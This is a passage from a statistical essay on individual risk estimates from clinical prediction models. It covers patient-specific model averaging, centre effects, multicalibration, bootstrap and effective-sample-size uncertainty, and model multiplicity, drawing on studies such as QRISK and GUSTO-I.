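Choosing one of these for everybody would ignore the possibility that different features matter for different patients. Rizopoulos and colleagues used Bayesian model averaging instead, in which the patient's estimate is a weighted average of the five models' estimates. The weight on a model is the probability that it is the right one, given the data:

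p(Mₖ | Dⱼ(t), Dₙ) = p(Dⱼ(t) | Mₖ) × p(Dₙ | Mₖ) × p(Mₖ) / (the same product summed over all five models)

Dₙ is the cohort's data, and Dⱼ(t) is what is known about patient j at time t, including her characteristics, her readings and the fact that she has had no event. A model's weight is proportional to how well it accounts for this patient's data so far, times how well it accounts for the cohort's data, times its prior weight, which was one fifth for every model. The cohort term is the same at every visit, so any change in the weights between visits comes from the patient's data.

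The researchers left three patients out of the fitting and then calculated model weights for each of them after every visit. Only two models ever got appreciable weight, the one with value and slope and the one with the accumulated total. The table shows the results for Patient 20, a 64-year-old woman.

| Years | Gradient (mmHg) | Weight, value and slope | Weight, accumulated total |
|---|---|---|---|
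| 2.9 | 16 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 3.9 | 13 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 4.9 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 7.0 | 7 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 8.4 | 14 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 10.3 | 16 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 12.1 | 21 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 14.2 | 13 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Over the first three visits, the weight on the value-and-slope model went from 0.43 to 1.00 and then to 0.02. Rizopoulos and colleagues take such changes as convincing evidence that no single model is best for all patients at all times. The first change made little practical difference, since all five models gave her very similar predictions at the first two visits. The models' predictions differed much more for Patient 81, a 39-year-old man whose gradient rose steeply. Between his last two visits, his gradient rose only from 96 to 100 mmHg, but the weight on the value-and-slope model went from 0.19 to 0.99.

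The researchers tested the method on simulated cohorts of 300 patients. Because they had set the link between marker and event themselves, they could calculate each patient's true probability of remaining event-free and compare it with the predictions. The averaged predictions came close to those of the correct model, even when that model was not among those averaged. In one scenario they were considerably better, because the correct model's predictions were accurate on average but varied widely.

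These results favour averaging over relying on one model, but they provide little evidence about patient-specific weights. The researchers compared predictions with simulated true risks and did not check the averaged predictions against real patients' outcomes. In each scenario, the same link held for every patient, so there were no unusual patients to identify. The researchers also did not compare the method with weights that are the same for everyone.

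### Learning or noise

Patient 20's third reading was a gradient of zero, between readings of 13 and 7. It may well be a measurement or recording error, and it changed the odds between the two models by a factor of more than 7,000. Later readings that look ordinary had even larger effects. The reading at 8.4 years changed the odds by a factor of more than 13,000 in favour of the value and slope model, and the next one changed them by at least as much in the other direction. The evidence did not accumulate in favour of either model over 14 years, as it should have if one of them described her better.

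The source of so much evidence is also unclear. The models differ in how they link the gradient to the risk, and the only information about her risk is that she has had no event yet. If her chance of reaching the next visit without an event were 95% under one model and 80% under the other, reaching it would change the odds in favour of the first model by a factor of only 1.2. The rest must come from how well each model predicted the reading itself, although the estimates for the gradient curve differed much less between models than the estimates for the risk. The calculation also approximates a difficult integral, and errors in the approximation may have contributed.

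Weights near 0 or 1 are a known weakness of the method. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) discusses a case with only two candidate probabilities, 0.2 and 0.8, neither of which is true. If these were the only options for the chance of heads on a fair coin, both would be equally wrong. But each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by 4, and each tail divides them by 4, so 55 heads in 100 tosses give odds of 4¹⁰, about a million to one. A result at least this lopsided, in either direction, happens in more than a third of such experiments.

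Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found the same behaviour in published research. In a well-known comparison of nine models of the economy, one model had a probability of 0.99. When the researchers resampled the data 1,000 times and recalculated the probabilities, some model exceeded 0.99 in 35% of the samples, but it was not always the same one, and five different models did so at least once. They showed mathematically that such overconfidence is likely when the models approximate reality in very different ways, when they are flexible in ways they do not share, or when they understate how variable the data are. A model that assumes well-behaved measurement errors would have the last of these problems with an isolated reading of zero.

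None of this proves that Patient 20's weights were pure noise. A simple check would be to recalculate them without the suspicious reading, or after changing each reading by a plausible measurement error. If most of the weight then shifts to the other model, the weights are not evidence about her. A stronger test would be to check, in many patients with known outcomes, whether the model with the higher weight at each visit gave the better prediction.

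### Weights that minimise the cohort's error

Rizopoulos himself later criticised the method, writing with Taylor that one model often gets most of the weight even when the competing models differ little, and that the weights are not designed to make predictions accurate. Their alternative, super learning, chooses the weights that give the best predictions for patients held out of the fitting. These weights can change with follow-up time but are the same for every patient.

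Hashemi, Baghfalaki and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic prediction of an event using multiple longitudinal markers*, use the same principle to combine joint models that each contain only one or two markers. For patients who are event-free at time s, the estimated risk over the next t years is

πᵢ(s, t) = Σₖ wₖ(s, t) × πᵢₖ(s, t)

where πᵢₖ is patient i's estimate from model k. The weights wₖ are positive, add up to one and minimise the cohort's Brier score in that time window. They carry no subscript i, because they don't depend on the patient.

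The researchers tested this method on 1,968 older people in France, 482 of whom died, using seventeen markers ranging from blood pressure to brain volume. Its AUC for death within five years was 0.68 at enrolment, 0.73 five years later and 0.74 after ten years, compared with 0.63, 0.62 and 0.71 for landmarking with each marker's latest value. In simulations where a marker's importance changed over time, the averaged predictions did about as well as whichever single model was best at the time.

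Choosing weights to minimise the cohort's error also has the original problem, because in the example with typical and unusual patients, the typical ones would largely determine the weights. A simulation by Rizopoulos and Taylor is similar. Of 750 patients, 450 followed one model and 60 followed each of five others. Minimising a measure called cross-entropy gave more weight to models that resembled the majority's, while minimising the Brier score favoured no model. In both cases, a patient from one of the small groups got the same mixture of models as everyone else.

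Cohort weights can be poorly determined too. Only 28 of the 3,634 prostate cancer patients in Rizopoulos and Taylor's data had a metastasis between years four and seven. Over that period, minimising cross-entropy gave one of the twelve models a weight of 0.80, while minimising the Brier score gave it 0.08 and made all twelve weights practically equal. Rizopoulos and Taylor advise having at least 10 to 15 events in each time interval, but this example suggests that even twice as many may not be enough to determine the weights well.

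Hashemi and colleagues object that a tool with patient-specific weights cannot be applied to new patients or validated on independent data. The first claim is mistaken. Rizopoulos and colleagues calculated weights for three patients they had left out, and *The R Package JMbayes for Fitting Joint Models* (Rizopoulos, 2014) describes software that includes the method. Validation is also possible. A researcher could calculate both patient-specific and cohort weights for a new cohort, find the patients whose two estimates clearly differ, and see which estimates were closer to the outcomes. Until patient-specific weights pass such a test, cohort weights seem the safer default, because researchers have at least chosen them for accuracy.

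### Differences between practices and hospitals

A patient's clinic is easier to identify than her hidden type. Researchers at the University of Manchester examined the records of 3.6 million patients at 392 general practices and added a random effect for each practice to QRISK3. As Pulse Today reported, a QRISK3 score of 10% corresponded to a risk between 7.2% and 13.7%, depending on the practice. Discrimination and calibration over the whole cohort were about the same with and without the practice effects, so these measures would not have revealed the variation between practices.

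Whether a doctor should act on the practice's figure depends on why it differs. The study's leader, Tjeerd van Staa, mentioned both how practices record data and risk factors missing from the model. If a practice's patients smoke more heavily than the model accounts for, their higher risk is real. If a practice has a low rate because its staff often fail to record heart attacks, its patients are not at lower risk, and lowering their estimates would deprive some of them of a statin. The random effect does not show which explanation applies. Samuel Finnikin, a GP, defended the scores because without them doctors would have only their clinical judgement, which is much less accurate. That is a good reason to keep QRISK3, but it does not justify ignoring a practice's own record.

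How well a model ranks patients also varies between places. Statistics Views' *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models* summarises an analysis of 469 models, in which a model's AUC typically varied by about 0.05 between settings. A model with an average AUC of 0.7 could therefore have 0.6 in one hospital and 0.8 in another, and validating it in more places would not reduce that spread. Calibration varies most of all, according to *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling* (2025). The paper gives methods for drawing a separate calibration curve for each hospital and an interval for the curve expected in a new hospital.

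The direct remedy is a centre-specific prediction. Wynants, Vergouwe and colleagues (2018), in *Does ignoring clustering in multicenter data influence the performance of prediction models?*, use a logistic regression in which each centre j has its own intercept:

log odds of the event = α + aⱼ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

The aⱼ are random effects with mean 0 and variance τ². As with one patient's blood pressure readings, the estimate of aⱼ shrinks towards zero when a centre has contributed few patients.

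In the example, a model estimates the risk that an ovarian mass is malignant, using data from 3,506 women at 21 centres. The variance between centres, τ², was 0.59, which is large. A woman with a 20% risk at an average centre would have a risk of about 35% at a centre one standard deviation above the average and about 10% at one standard deviation below. The risk presumably varies partly because specialist hospitals receive the suspicious cases.

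In 2,224 later patients from 15 of the centres, the AUC within centres was 0.88 with or without the centre effects. This was expected because adding the same number to every patient's score at a centre leaves their order unchanged. The centre effects did improve calibration. Within centres, the odds of malignancy were on average about 50% higher than the standard model predicted, and about 30% higher than the model with centre effects predicted. Some error remained because malignancy had become more common at 12 of the 15 centres, and random effects estimated from older data cannot reflect that change.

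Centre-specific predictions need data from many centres, because τ², which determines how much to shrink each centre's effect, is estimated across centres. Wynants and colleagues cite a guideline of at least 50, and suggest a separate fixed intercept for each centre when there are only about five. A centre that was not in the development data has no estimated effect, so it can use the average centre's intercept, borrow one from a similar centre or estimate its own from its event rate. It can also use the average prediction across all centres, but that tends to be too close to the overall event rate. Modelling centre effects is not always worthwhile. In simulations with mild differences between centres, which Wynants and colleagues consider typical, an ordinary regression was calibrated almost as well. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies* likewise notes that ignoring centres harms calibration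 more when the centres differ more.

### Calibration within many groups at once

A clinic is only one of the groups a patient belongs to. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced, requires calibration by estimated risk in every group on a list G, where the groups may overlap:

P(y = 1, given p = v and the patient is in g) = v, for every estimate v and every group g in G

The list might include women over 75, people with schizophrenia and patients of a particular hospital. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) calculates a total for each group. It takes the gap between estimate and event rate at each estimate, weights it by the share of the whole cohort that is in the group and received that estimate, and adds up the results. The multicalibration error is the largest of these totals.

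In the invented cohort of 400 patients, Model A, which used only the first of two predictors, has no calibration error overall. But among the 200 patients with the second predictor, the event rate is 15% where the model predicts 10%, and 25% where it predicts 20%. Each gap of 0.05 affects a quarter of the cohort, so the multicalibration error is 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.025.

One way to remove the error is to find patients in the same group with the same estimate whose event rate differs from it, change their estimate to that rate, and repeat until no gaps remain. Correcting a gap of size d for a share w of the cohort lowers the Brier score by w × d². For model A, four corrections of 0.05, each to a quarter of the patients, lower the score from 0.125 to 0.1225, which is the score of a model that uses both predictors. The corrections improve the estimates for these groups without making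 anyone else's worse, which is what a hospital with typical and unusual patients would want.

With real data, the observed event rate is uncertain. If the true rate is 15% and the model estimates 10%, replacing that estimate with the rate observed in fewer than about 50 patients adds more error on average than it removes. Checking an estimate near 10% to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 patients in the group with that estimate. If the group makes up 1% of the cohort and its members are spread evenly over ten levels of estimated risk, this requires a cohort of about 140,000.

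*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* studies predictions that must be calibrated within every group on a list. It proves that if the list lengthens as the acceptable error ε shrinks, the number of patients required grows roughly as 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. Halving the error then takes about eight times as many patients instead of four. For a fixed list the growth is again 1/ε², but the simplest method estimates a separate rate for every combination of groups, and twenty overlapping groups can form about a million combinations. These results do not give the number of patients that a particular hospital needs.

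Because multicalibration error is weighted by group size, a low value can also occur alongside a large error for rare patients. An error of 0.005 guarantees an average gap of at most 5 percentage points in a group with 10% of the patients, but allows a gap of 50 points in a group with 1%. Anyone worried about rare patients therefore also needs the gap within each group.

A hospital can calculate the gaps for a short list of named groups directly from its own records. But when the groups are all those that a family of rules could define, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that measuring an existing model's error can take more computation than learning a multicalibrated model. This is a problem for a hospital that only wants to check a model it has bought.

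Someone also has to choose the groups for multicalibration in advance, and *Clustered Calibration* (2025) points out that the method may overlook groups that nobody chose. The paper proposes finding further groups by clustering patients whom a trained model represents as similar. This could reveal a type of patient that no doctor had thought to name. It is less likely to help a patient whom the model has never learned to distinguish from the majority, because she will be in the same cluster as they are.

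## How far one patient's estimate depends on the sample and the model

Even if a model has no known error in any group a woman belongs to, the risk it gives her depends partly on which patients' records its developers happened to collect and on the choices they made in building it. Other records or choices would have produced a different number, and the model's performance figures don't show how different.

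Barreñada and colleagues divide this variation into three kinds. Estimation uncertainty exists because developers fit a model to one finite sample. Model uncertainty exists because other defensible choices, such as a random forest instead of a regression, would give a different estimate. Applicability uncertainty exists because measurements and populations differ between where developers built the model and where a doctor uses it. For example, two hospitals may measure the same tumour differently, or one may see sicker patients. A larger sample reliably reduces estimation uncertainty but may do little about the other two.

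### Refitting the model to resampled patients

The direct way to measure estimation uncertainty would be to collect many samples of the same size, fit a model to each and see how much one patient's estimate varies. The bootstrap, which researchers also use to correct a model's apparent performance for overfitting, imitates this with a single sample:

1. From the n patients in the development data, draw n at random with replacement. Some patients will appear more than once, and about 37% will not appear at all.
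2. Build a new model on this sample, repeating every step that used the data, including the selection of predictors and any tuning.
3. Calculate the patient's risk with the new model and save the result.
4. Repeat at least 200 times.

The standard deviation of the saved estimates is the standard error of the patient's risk, and the middle 95% of them gives an interval. If step 2 left out the selection of predictors, the estimate would look more stable than it is.

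*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the interval around a patient's estimated risk depends on sample size. The researchers used data from GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving drugs, to build two models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack. One used all 40,830 patients, of whom 2,851 died, and the other used a random 500, of whom 35 died. They then calculated intervals for the same five patients under both models. The small-sample model put one patient's risk at 24%, with an interval from about 8% to 58%. The intervals from the full data were far narrower.

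A doctor usually can't calculate such an interval, because developers publish only the final equation. The development records are confidential, and refitting a model hundreds of times for each new patient would take too long. The developers could save all the bootstrap models and supply them along with the main model. Software would then run each one on the new patient and report the spread of the estimates.

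### The number of patients behind an estimate

A standard error can also be expressed as a number of patients. If N patients share a risk p, the event rate observed among them has a variance of p(1 − p)/N. Setting this equal to the variance of the model's estimate and solving for N gives the effective sample size:

effective sample size = p(1 − p) / (variance of the estimate)

Suppose the estimate is 10%, so p(1 − p) is 0.09. With a standard error of 0.03, the effective sample size is 0.09/0.03², or 100. The estimate is then as precise as an event rate observed in 100 patients just like this one. With a standard error of 0.15, the effective sample size is only 4, even if the developers had a million records.

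Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, compared five types of model on the GUSTO-I data. They fitted each model to the same 23,034 American patients, using the same candidate predictors, and tested it on 17,796 patients from other countries. The C statistics were all 0.82 or 0.83. The last column of the table gives the standard error that corresponds to each median effective sample size, for a patient whose estimated risk of death is 7%, the average in the trial.

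| Model | Median effective sample size | Lowest and highest | Standard error at a risk of 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 to 63,125 | 0.5 points |
| Elastic net (regression with shrunken weights) | 1,930 | 59 to 6,299 | 0.6 points |
| XGBoost (decision trees built in sequence) | 353 | 3 to 2,595 | 1.4 points |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 to 942 | 1.8 points |
| Random forest (an average of many trees) | 4 | 1 to 1,643 | 13 points |

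The random forest's figure is probably too pessimistic for a new patient. Thomassen and colleagues used a bootstrap that keeps every patient and simulates new outcomes from the fitted model, and they calculated the effective sample sizes for those same patients. A random forest can reproduce the outcomes it was fitted to almost exactly, so each patient's estimate changed sharply with their own simulated outcome. This can't happen for a patient who wasn't in the data. This bootstrap was still the more accurate of the two they tried. In simulations, ordinary resampling greatly overestimated the random forest's effective sample sizes and underestimated the neural network's.

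The highest figure for logistic regression, 63,125, is larger than the whole development sample. This is possible because a regression uses all patients to estimate its weights, and because a very low risk can vary only slightly in absolute terms. If the risk is 1% and the standard error of its log odds is 0.05, the standard error of the risk is about 0.05 percentage points. Estimating the event rate that precisely by counting events would take about 40,000 patients.

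An estimate can have a large effective sample size and still be wrong. A model that gave all 23,034 patients the average risk of 7% would have an effective sample size of 23,034 for each patient, but it would be useless. The calculation assumes that the model has the correct form, so a rigid model gets a high figure partly by ignoring differences between patients. Low figures are more informative. Even with logistic regression, at least one patient's estimate had an effective sample size of only 12. Barreñada and colleagues mention a proposal to withhold any estimate with an effective sample size below 10. This standard is lenient, since at a risk of 10% it allows a standard error of more than 9 percentage points.

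Patients with unusual combinations of characteristics tend to have low figures. Riley and colleagues describe a study of people starting chemotherapy in which estimates were more uncertain for Black patients than for other ethnic groups.

### A biopsy decision close to the threshold

Estimation uncertainty can apparently change a decision even when nobody reports an interval. Riley and colleagues imagine a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 5% or more. The fitted equation gives him a risk of 5.1%, so he would choose the biopsy. The bootstrap estimates for him have a mean of 4.7% and a median of 4.3%. They recommend using the mean, which would lead him to decline the biopsy.

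They weigh benefit B against harm H, as when setting a decision threshold. At risk p, a biopsy has an expected value of p × B − (1 − p) × H. This value is linear in p, so averaging it over all the risks the patient might have gives the same result as calculating it at his average risk. For a given mean risk, the width of the distribution therefore does not affect the decision.

The argument is sound if the distribution describes what one should believe about the man's risk, as it does in a Bayesian analysis. A bootstrap distribution only approximates this. The bootstrap treats the original model as the truth and the refitted models as estimates of it. Here those estimates were 0.4 percentage points too low on average. If the original model underestimates the man's risk by the same amount, his risk is about 5.5% and he should have the biopsy. Statisticians routinely correct for bias this way,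 so the same simulation can support either decision.

He loses little whichever he chooses. With a threshold of 5%, H is one nineteenth of B. If his risk is really 4.7%, having the biopsy leaves him worse off, on average, by about 0.3% of the benefit that a man with cancer would get from it. The width of the distribution matters more for deciding whether to have a further test first. Another blood test or a scan may be worthwhile if 60% of the bootstrap estimates lie below the threshold and 40% above it, but probably isn't if nearly all of them lie on one side.

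### More predictors and a falling event rate

Estimation uncertainty almost disappears with millions of patients, but model uncertainty does not. Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known demonstration in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*. They fitted six versions of QRISK, A to F, to the records of 3.86 million patients at 392 English general practices. Model A had the predictors of QRISK2, the version doctors used at the time, and each later model added something. The table shows results for the women whose risk was 9% to 10% under model A. Their average confidence interval under that model was only 9.1% to 9.9%.

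| Model | What it adds | Middle 95% of these women's new estimates |
|---|---|---|
| B | The extra predictors in QRISK3 | 8.0% to 13.5% |
| C | Alcohol abuse, anxiety, a thickened heart muscle, numbers of medical records and prescriptions | 7.7% to 16.1% |
| D | The date on which the patient entered the study | 4.9% to 15.0% |
| E | Region of England | 4.6% to 15.5% |
| F | Plausible individual values for missing measurements, instead of averages | 4.4% to 16.3% |

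Harrell's C, a form of AUC for survival data, was 0.86 or 0.87 for every model in women and 0.84 or 0.85 in men. Yet of the 2,602 women in the test cohort who were just below the 10% threshold for a statin under model A, 765 were at or above it under model F.

The range of 4.4% to 16.3% shows how much model F's estimates vary among women who had similar estimates from model A, not the margin of error for any one of them. Some variation is expected when a model uses more information, and both models can be well calibrated because their estimates refer to different reference classes. Model C's estimate is higher for a woman with alcohol problems and fifty prescriptions a year because it takes those facts into account.

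The largest change came with model D, which lowered the bottom of the range from 7.7% to 4.9%. Among otherwise similar patients, the rate of new cases of cardiovascular disease fell by about 4% a year, or about a third over ten years. A model that ignores the date, such as model C, averages over everyone who entered the study between 1998 and 2015, so its estimates are too low for patients from the early years and too high for those from the later ones. A woman with an estimate of 12% based on the rates of ten years ago should now have one of about 8%. If the decline was real and continued, model C's estimates were also too high for patients who saw a doctor in 2016.

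Using model F instead of model A could have changed treatment for millions of people. Pate and colleagues calculated that 6.65 million people in England had a risk of 10% or more under model A at the start of 2016, and that 3.79 million of them would fall below 10% under model F. These figures extrapolate the trend to people who had not yet been followed for ten years. Wider use of statins may have caused part of the decline, but the decline was even steeper, at 6% a year, among people already taking them. Changes in how practices record disease could also have contributed, and the researchers wanted this examined before anyone built the trend into QRISK.

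Harrell's C hardly changed because age already ranks most pairs of patients correctly. Checking calibration in recent patients would detect the problem better, but their ten-year outcomes won't be known for ten years, and the trend may have changed by then.

### Nineteen methods with the same C statistic

Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models*, used the QRISK3 predictors to compare 19 techniques, including random forests, neural networks and several kinds of regression, on 3.66 million patients from the same database. The C statistics were all about 0.87. Patients with a risk of 9.5% to 10.5% under QRISK3 had risks of 2.9% to 9.2% under one random forest and 2.4% to 7.2% under one neural network. Of the 223,815 patients above a threshold of 7.5% under QRISK3, 57.8% would fall below it under another model.

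Almost all these differences go in the same direction, and much of the reason is an error in how some models treat patients who leave the database early. Most patients move away, change practice or die of something else before ten years are up. Only 0.45 million of the 3.66 million had a cardiovascular event or stayed for the full ten years. Survival models such as QRISK3 count a patient who leaves after two years as event-free for those two years, but many standard machine-learning programs count the same patient as event-free for all ten, so their estimates are far too low. Li and colleagues point this out, and the underestimation is visible in their calibration plots but not in the Brier scores, which were about 0.03 for every model.

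So the study is weaker evidence for model uncertainty than its headline figures suggest, because a doctor would have good reason to reject the models that don't account for patients who left the study early. This error explains only part of the disagreement between models, however. Removing those patients changed the level of the estimates, but the models disagreed about individuals as much as before. Even the same algorithm gave different risks in different software packages, which have different settings.

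### An experiment with 59,400 models

Barreñada and colleagues varied the sample, the model and the data in one experiment and measured how each changed the risk estimates for the same patients. Their example is a woman with an ovarian tumour who is due for surgery. A specialist cancer surgeon should operate if the risk of malignancy is high enough, and a common threshold is 10%.

They set aside 100 patients from the university hospital in Leuven as a fixed test set. Their preferred model was a logistic regression with six predictors: age, the tumour's largest diameter, the proportion of solid tissue, the blood marker CA125, whether both ovaries had tumours, and whether the tumour had small projections with blood flow. They then defined 594 ways to build a model, made up of every combination of the following:

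- 33 modelling choices, of which 27 were forms of logistic regression and 6 were random forests or XGBoost models
- 6 ways of preparing the data, from two ways of measuring the tumour and three ways of handling missing CA125 results
- 3 hospitals as the source of the training patients, in Leuven, Malmö and Rome

For each of the 594 combinations, the researchers drew 100 random training samples and fitted a model to each. They did this with samples of 400, 2,000 and 10,000 patients, so every woman in the test set received 59,400 estimates at each sample size. Since each hospital had only about 1,000 real patients for training, they used software to generate 100,000 artificial patients per hospital with similar characteristics.

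The table gives the average width of the range that contains the middle 95% of a woman's estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also gives the average share of models whose estimates for her fall on the opposite side of the 10% threshold from the majority.

| Training patients | Range, sampling alone | Minority share, sampling alone | Range, all sources | Minority share, all sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
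| 400 | 0.22 | 6% | 0.46 | 12% |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 2% | 0.41 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 1% | 0.39 | 11% |

With 10,000 training patients, a confidence interval for the preferred model would make a patient's estimated risk look accurate to within a few percentage points. But across all the models, each woman's estimates spanned 39 percentage points on average, and one woman's spanned almost the whole scale from 0 to 100%. The mean AUC was 0.92 or 0.93 whether or not the extra sources of variation were included.

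Changing only the modelling choices gave an average range of 0.18 in a patient's estimated risk at the largest sample size, or 0.11 if the choices were limited to forms of regression. Changing only the hospital gave 0.11 for the preferred regression, and changing only the data preparation gave 0.09. These figures give only a rough idea of which source matters most, because three hospitals are too few to show the full variation between hospitals.

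The artificial patients reproduce the patterns in about 1,000 real ones per hospital, so a training set of 10,000 contains less information than 10,000 real women would provide. A hospital with about 1,000 real records therefore could not achieve a figure as low as 0.04. At a sample size of 400, the researchers could also use real patients, and the average range from all sources was 0.46 with either kind of data.

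A more serious limit is that the researchers chose the variations deliberately and weighted them equally, though some are bad practice. One splits each continuous predictor into high and low at the median, which discards information, and Barreñada and colleagues list needless splitting among the practices that experts discourage. Another fills in a missing CA125 result with the typical value for women with the same diagnosis, which can't be done for a new patient because her diagnosis isn't known yet. The range of 0.39 therefore reflects choices researchers might make, including bad ones. It doesn't correspond to a 95% probability, and a shorter list of choices would have given a smaller range.

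The models also differed in performance. With 10,000 training patients, the AUC of individual models ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, and some had a lower net benefit than operating on everyone. A careful hospital would reject those, although 100 test patients are too few to identify them all reliably. About 23% of the tumours in the Malmö data were malignant, compared with 37% in Leuven and 50% in Rome, so a hospital in Leuven would need to recalibrate a model from Malmö or Rome before using it. Recalibration would remove part of the disagreement between hospitals, much as a practice's own records can correct for local differences in risk.

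Barreñada and colleagues think that the limits of their experiment mostly make their estimate of uncertainty too low. All the models used the same six predictors, whereas real research teams would choose different ones, and the old hospital records allowed only a few variations in measurement. Their view is plausible for applicability uncertainty. For model uncertainty, however, including poor choices raises the estimate, and we cannot tell from the experiment which effect is larger. Even the narrower range of 0.11 for regressions alone is nearly three times the range from sampling.

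### When different estimates lead to different decisions

Model multiplicity occurs when several models have nearly equal cohort-level performance but give the same patient different risks. Models A and B in the invented cohort of 400 patients were an extreme case, with identical performance figures but opposite decisions for half the patients. Recent studies have measured how common such conflicts are in real models, and the results depend partly on the method used to count them.

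Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 neural networks to classify medical images, with 50 copies for each combination of image type and network design. The 50 copies differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. The share of test images on which at least two copies disagreed ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. A patient's ultrasound result could therefore depend on the random starting weights.

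The breast ultrasound data had only 546 training images and 156 test images, so the figure of 50% comes from the hardest conditions. The claim that the copies were equally valid also needs some care. By the researchers' main test, almost all copies were statistically indistinguishable, but with 156 images this allows error rates of 7% and 17% to count as equal. A second test, which compares two copies image by image, separated more of them. For one network design on abdominal CT scans, only 12% of the other copies were indistinguishable from the best one on the test images. (That comparison is a little unfair to the others, since the researchers picked the best copy after seeing the results.)

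Copies of more accurate models also disagreed less. On retinal scans, a larger network raised accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1% and the proportion of images on which all copies agreed by about 10 percentage points. Where the larger network was no more accurate, agreement hardly changed. Lockfisch and colleagues suggest using several copies together and passing an image to a doctor whenever they disagree. This made the remaining predictions more accurate and usually more stable. But all the copies can agree on a wrong diagnosis, as they did for some chest X-rays.

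A patient's risk estimate can vary a great deal without changing any decision. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, propose measuring variation in the estimate separately from variation in the decision. They retrain a model 100 times and record the width of the middle 95% of each patient's estimates. They also record the flip rate, which is the proportion of pairs of models that put the patient on opposite sides of the decision threshold. In the GUSTO-I data, neural networks gave much more variable estimates than logistic regression, and the variation was largest for patients at high risk. The threshold was only 7%, so a patient whose estimates ranged from 30% to 50% would get the same decision each time.

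Estimates that look very stable can also lead to different decisions. When an event is rare, all of a patient's estimates may lie between 9% and 11%, but at a threshold of 10% the decision is close to random. A hospital therefore needs to know the flip rate at the threshold it uses. For the man considering a biopsy, a flip between 4.7% and 5.1% matters little because both choices are about equally good at that risk. A flip between 2% and 30% would be far more serious, but the flip rate counts both equally.

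Miller and Blume also separated the effect of the data from the effect of random numbers in training. They simulated data with 500 training patients and looked at people whose true risk was between 40% and 50%. When they drew new training data each time, the spread of a person's risk estimates had an average width of 0.26 for a standard logistic regression and 0.49 for a neural network with two hidden layers. When they kept the data fixed and changed only the random numbers, the width was zero for the regression and 0.14 for the network. They describe the two effects on neural networks as comparable, which overstates the effect of the random numbers at this sample size. Still, a variation of 14 percentage points from the random numbers alone is hard to defend to a patient, particularly since the regression predicted about as well.

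The most reassuring result comes from outside medicine. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied a tool that Catalan prisons use to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend. They built 78 simple scoring systems with similar accuracy and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two systems picked at random agreed about a random person 91% of the time.

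In theory, the models could have agreed much less often than they did. Two models disagree about a yes/no prediction exactly when one is right and the other wrong, so they disagree most when they make errors on different people. If 78 models are each wrong about 35% of people and the errors are spread as evenly as possible across people, two models agree only 54% of the time on average. Singh and Castillo prove a general version of this lower bound. Their models mostly made errors on the same people, even though the scoring weights differed considerably, and disagreed mainly about people close to the threshold.

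This doesn't show that multiplicity is mild in general. The 78 systems all used the same data and the same type of score. They also had to meet extra conditions, such as never assigning a lower risk for a worse record, which Singh and Castillo suggest may have made the predictions more alike. The amount of multiplicity also depends on how disagreement is counted. Any two systems usually agreed, but all 78 agreed for only about 70% of people. By the measure Lockfisch and colleagues used for images, the other 30% had an arbitrary prediction.

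When the systems disagree about a prisoner's risk, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest estimate, to give the prisoner the benefit of the doubt. This doesn't apply as easily to medicine, because a patient with a low estimate may avoid an unnecessary operation but may also miss a treatment she needs.

### Using disagreement to correct a model

Two models may give the same patient risks of 20% and 10%, and no one can observe her true risk. Aaron Roth, Alexander Tolbert and Scott Weinstein showed in 2023 that it is still possible to say more about such a disagreement when the models disagree about many patients. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument and tests it.

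If two models' risk estimates differ substantially for many patients, at least one model must be inaccurate for an identifiable group of them. Let ε be the difference that counts as substantial, say 5 percentage points, and α the share of patients that counts as many, say 5%. When the estimates differ by more than ε for at least a share α of patients, those patients can be split by which model gives the higher risk. At least one of the two groups contains α/2 or more of all patients. Within that group, the models' average estimates differ by more than ε, so at least one average is off from the group's actual event rate by ε/2 or more. The patients' recorded outcomes show which.

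The researcher then shifts that model's estimates for the group until their average matches the event rate. Multicalibration makes the same kind of correction, but here the disagreement between the models determines the group, so nobody has to specify it in advance. Each correction lowers the model's Brier score by at least (α/2) × (ε/2)², or αε²/8, although the published theorem guarantees only half as much. The researcher compares the models again and repeats the procedure, which must end because no Brier score can fall below zero. When it ends, the share of patients for whom the models differ by more than ε is less than α.

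For the 100 patients with only the first predictor, model A predicts 20% and model B predicts 10%. Each is 5 points from the event rate, and the correction brings both to 15%. The same happens for the 100 patients with only the second predictor. The two models' estimates now match for all 400 patients, and each model's Brier score has improved from 0.125 to 0.12375. The treatment of the woman with only the first predictor used to depend on which model the hospital had bought, but both models now give the correct rate for her combination of predictors.

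But the two models' estimates had always agreed for the other 200 patients, and both are still wrong by 5 points for them. The procedure can't detect these errors because it applies only where the estimates differ. A model that uses both predictors is still better, with a Brier score of 0.1225.

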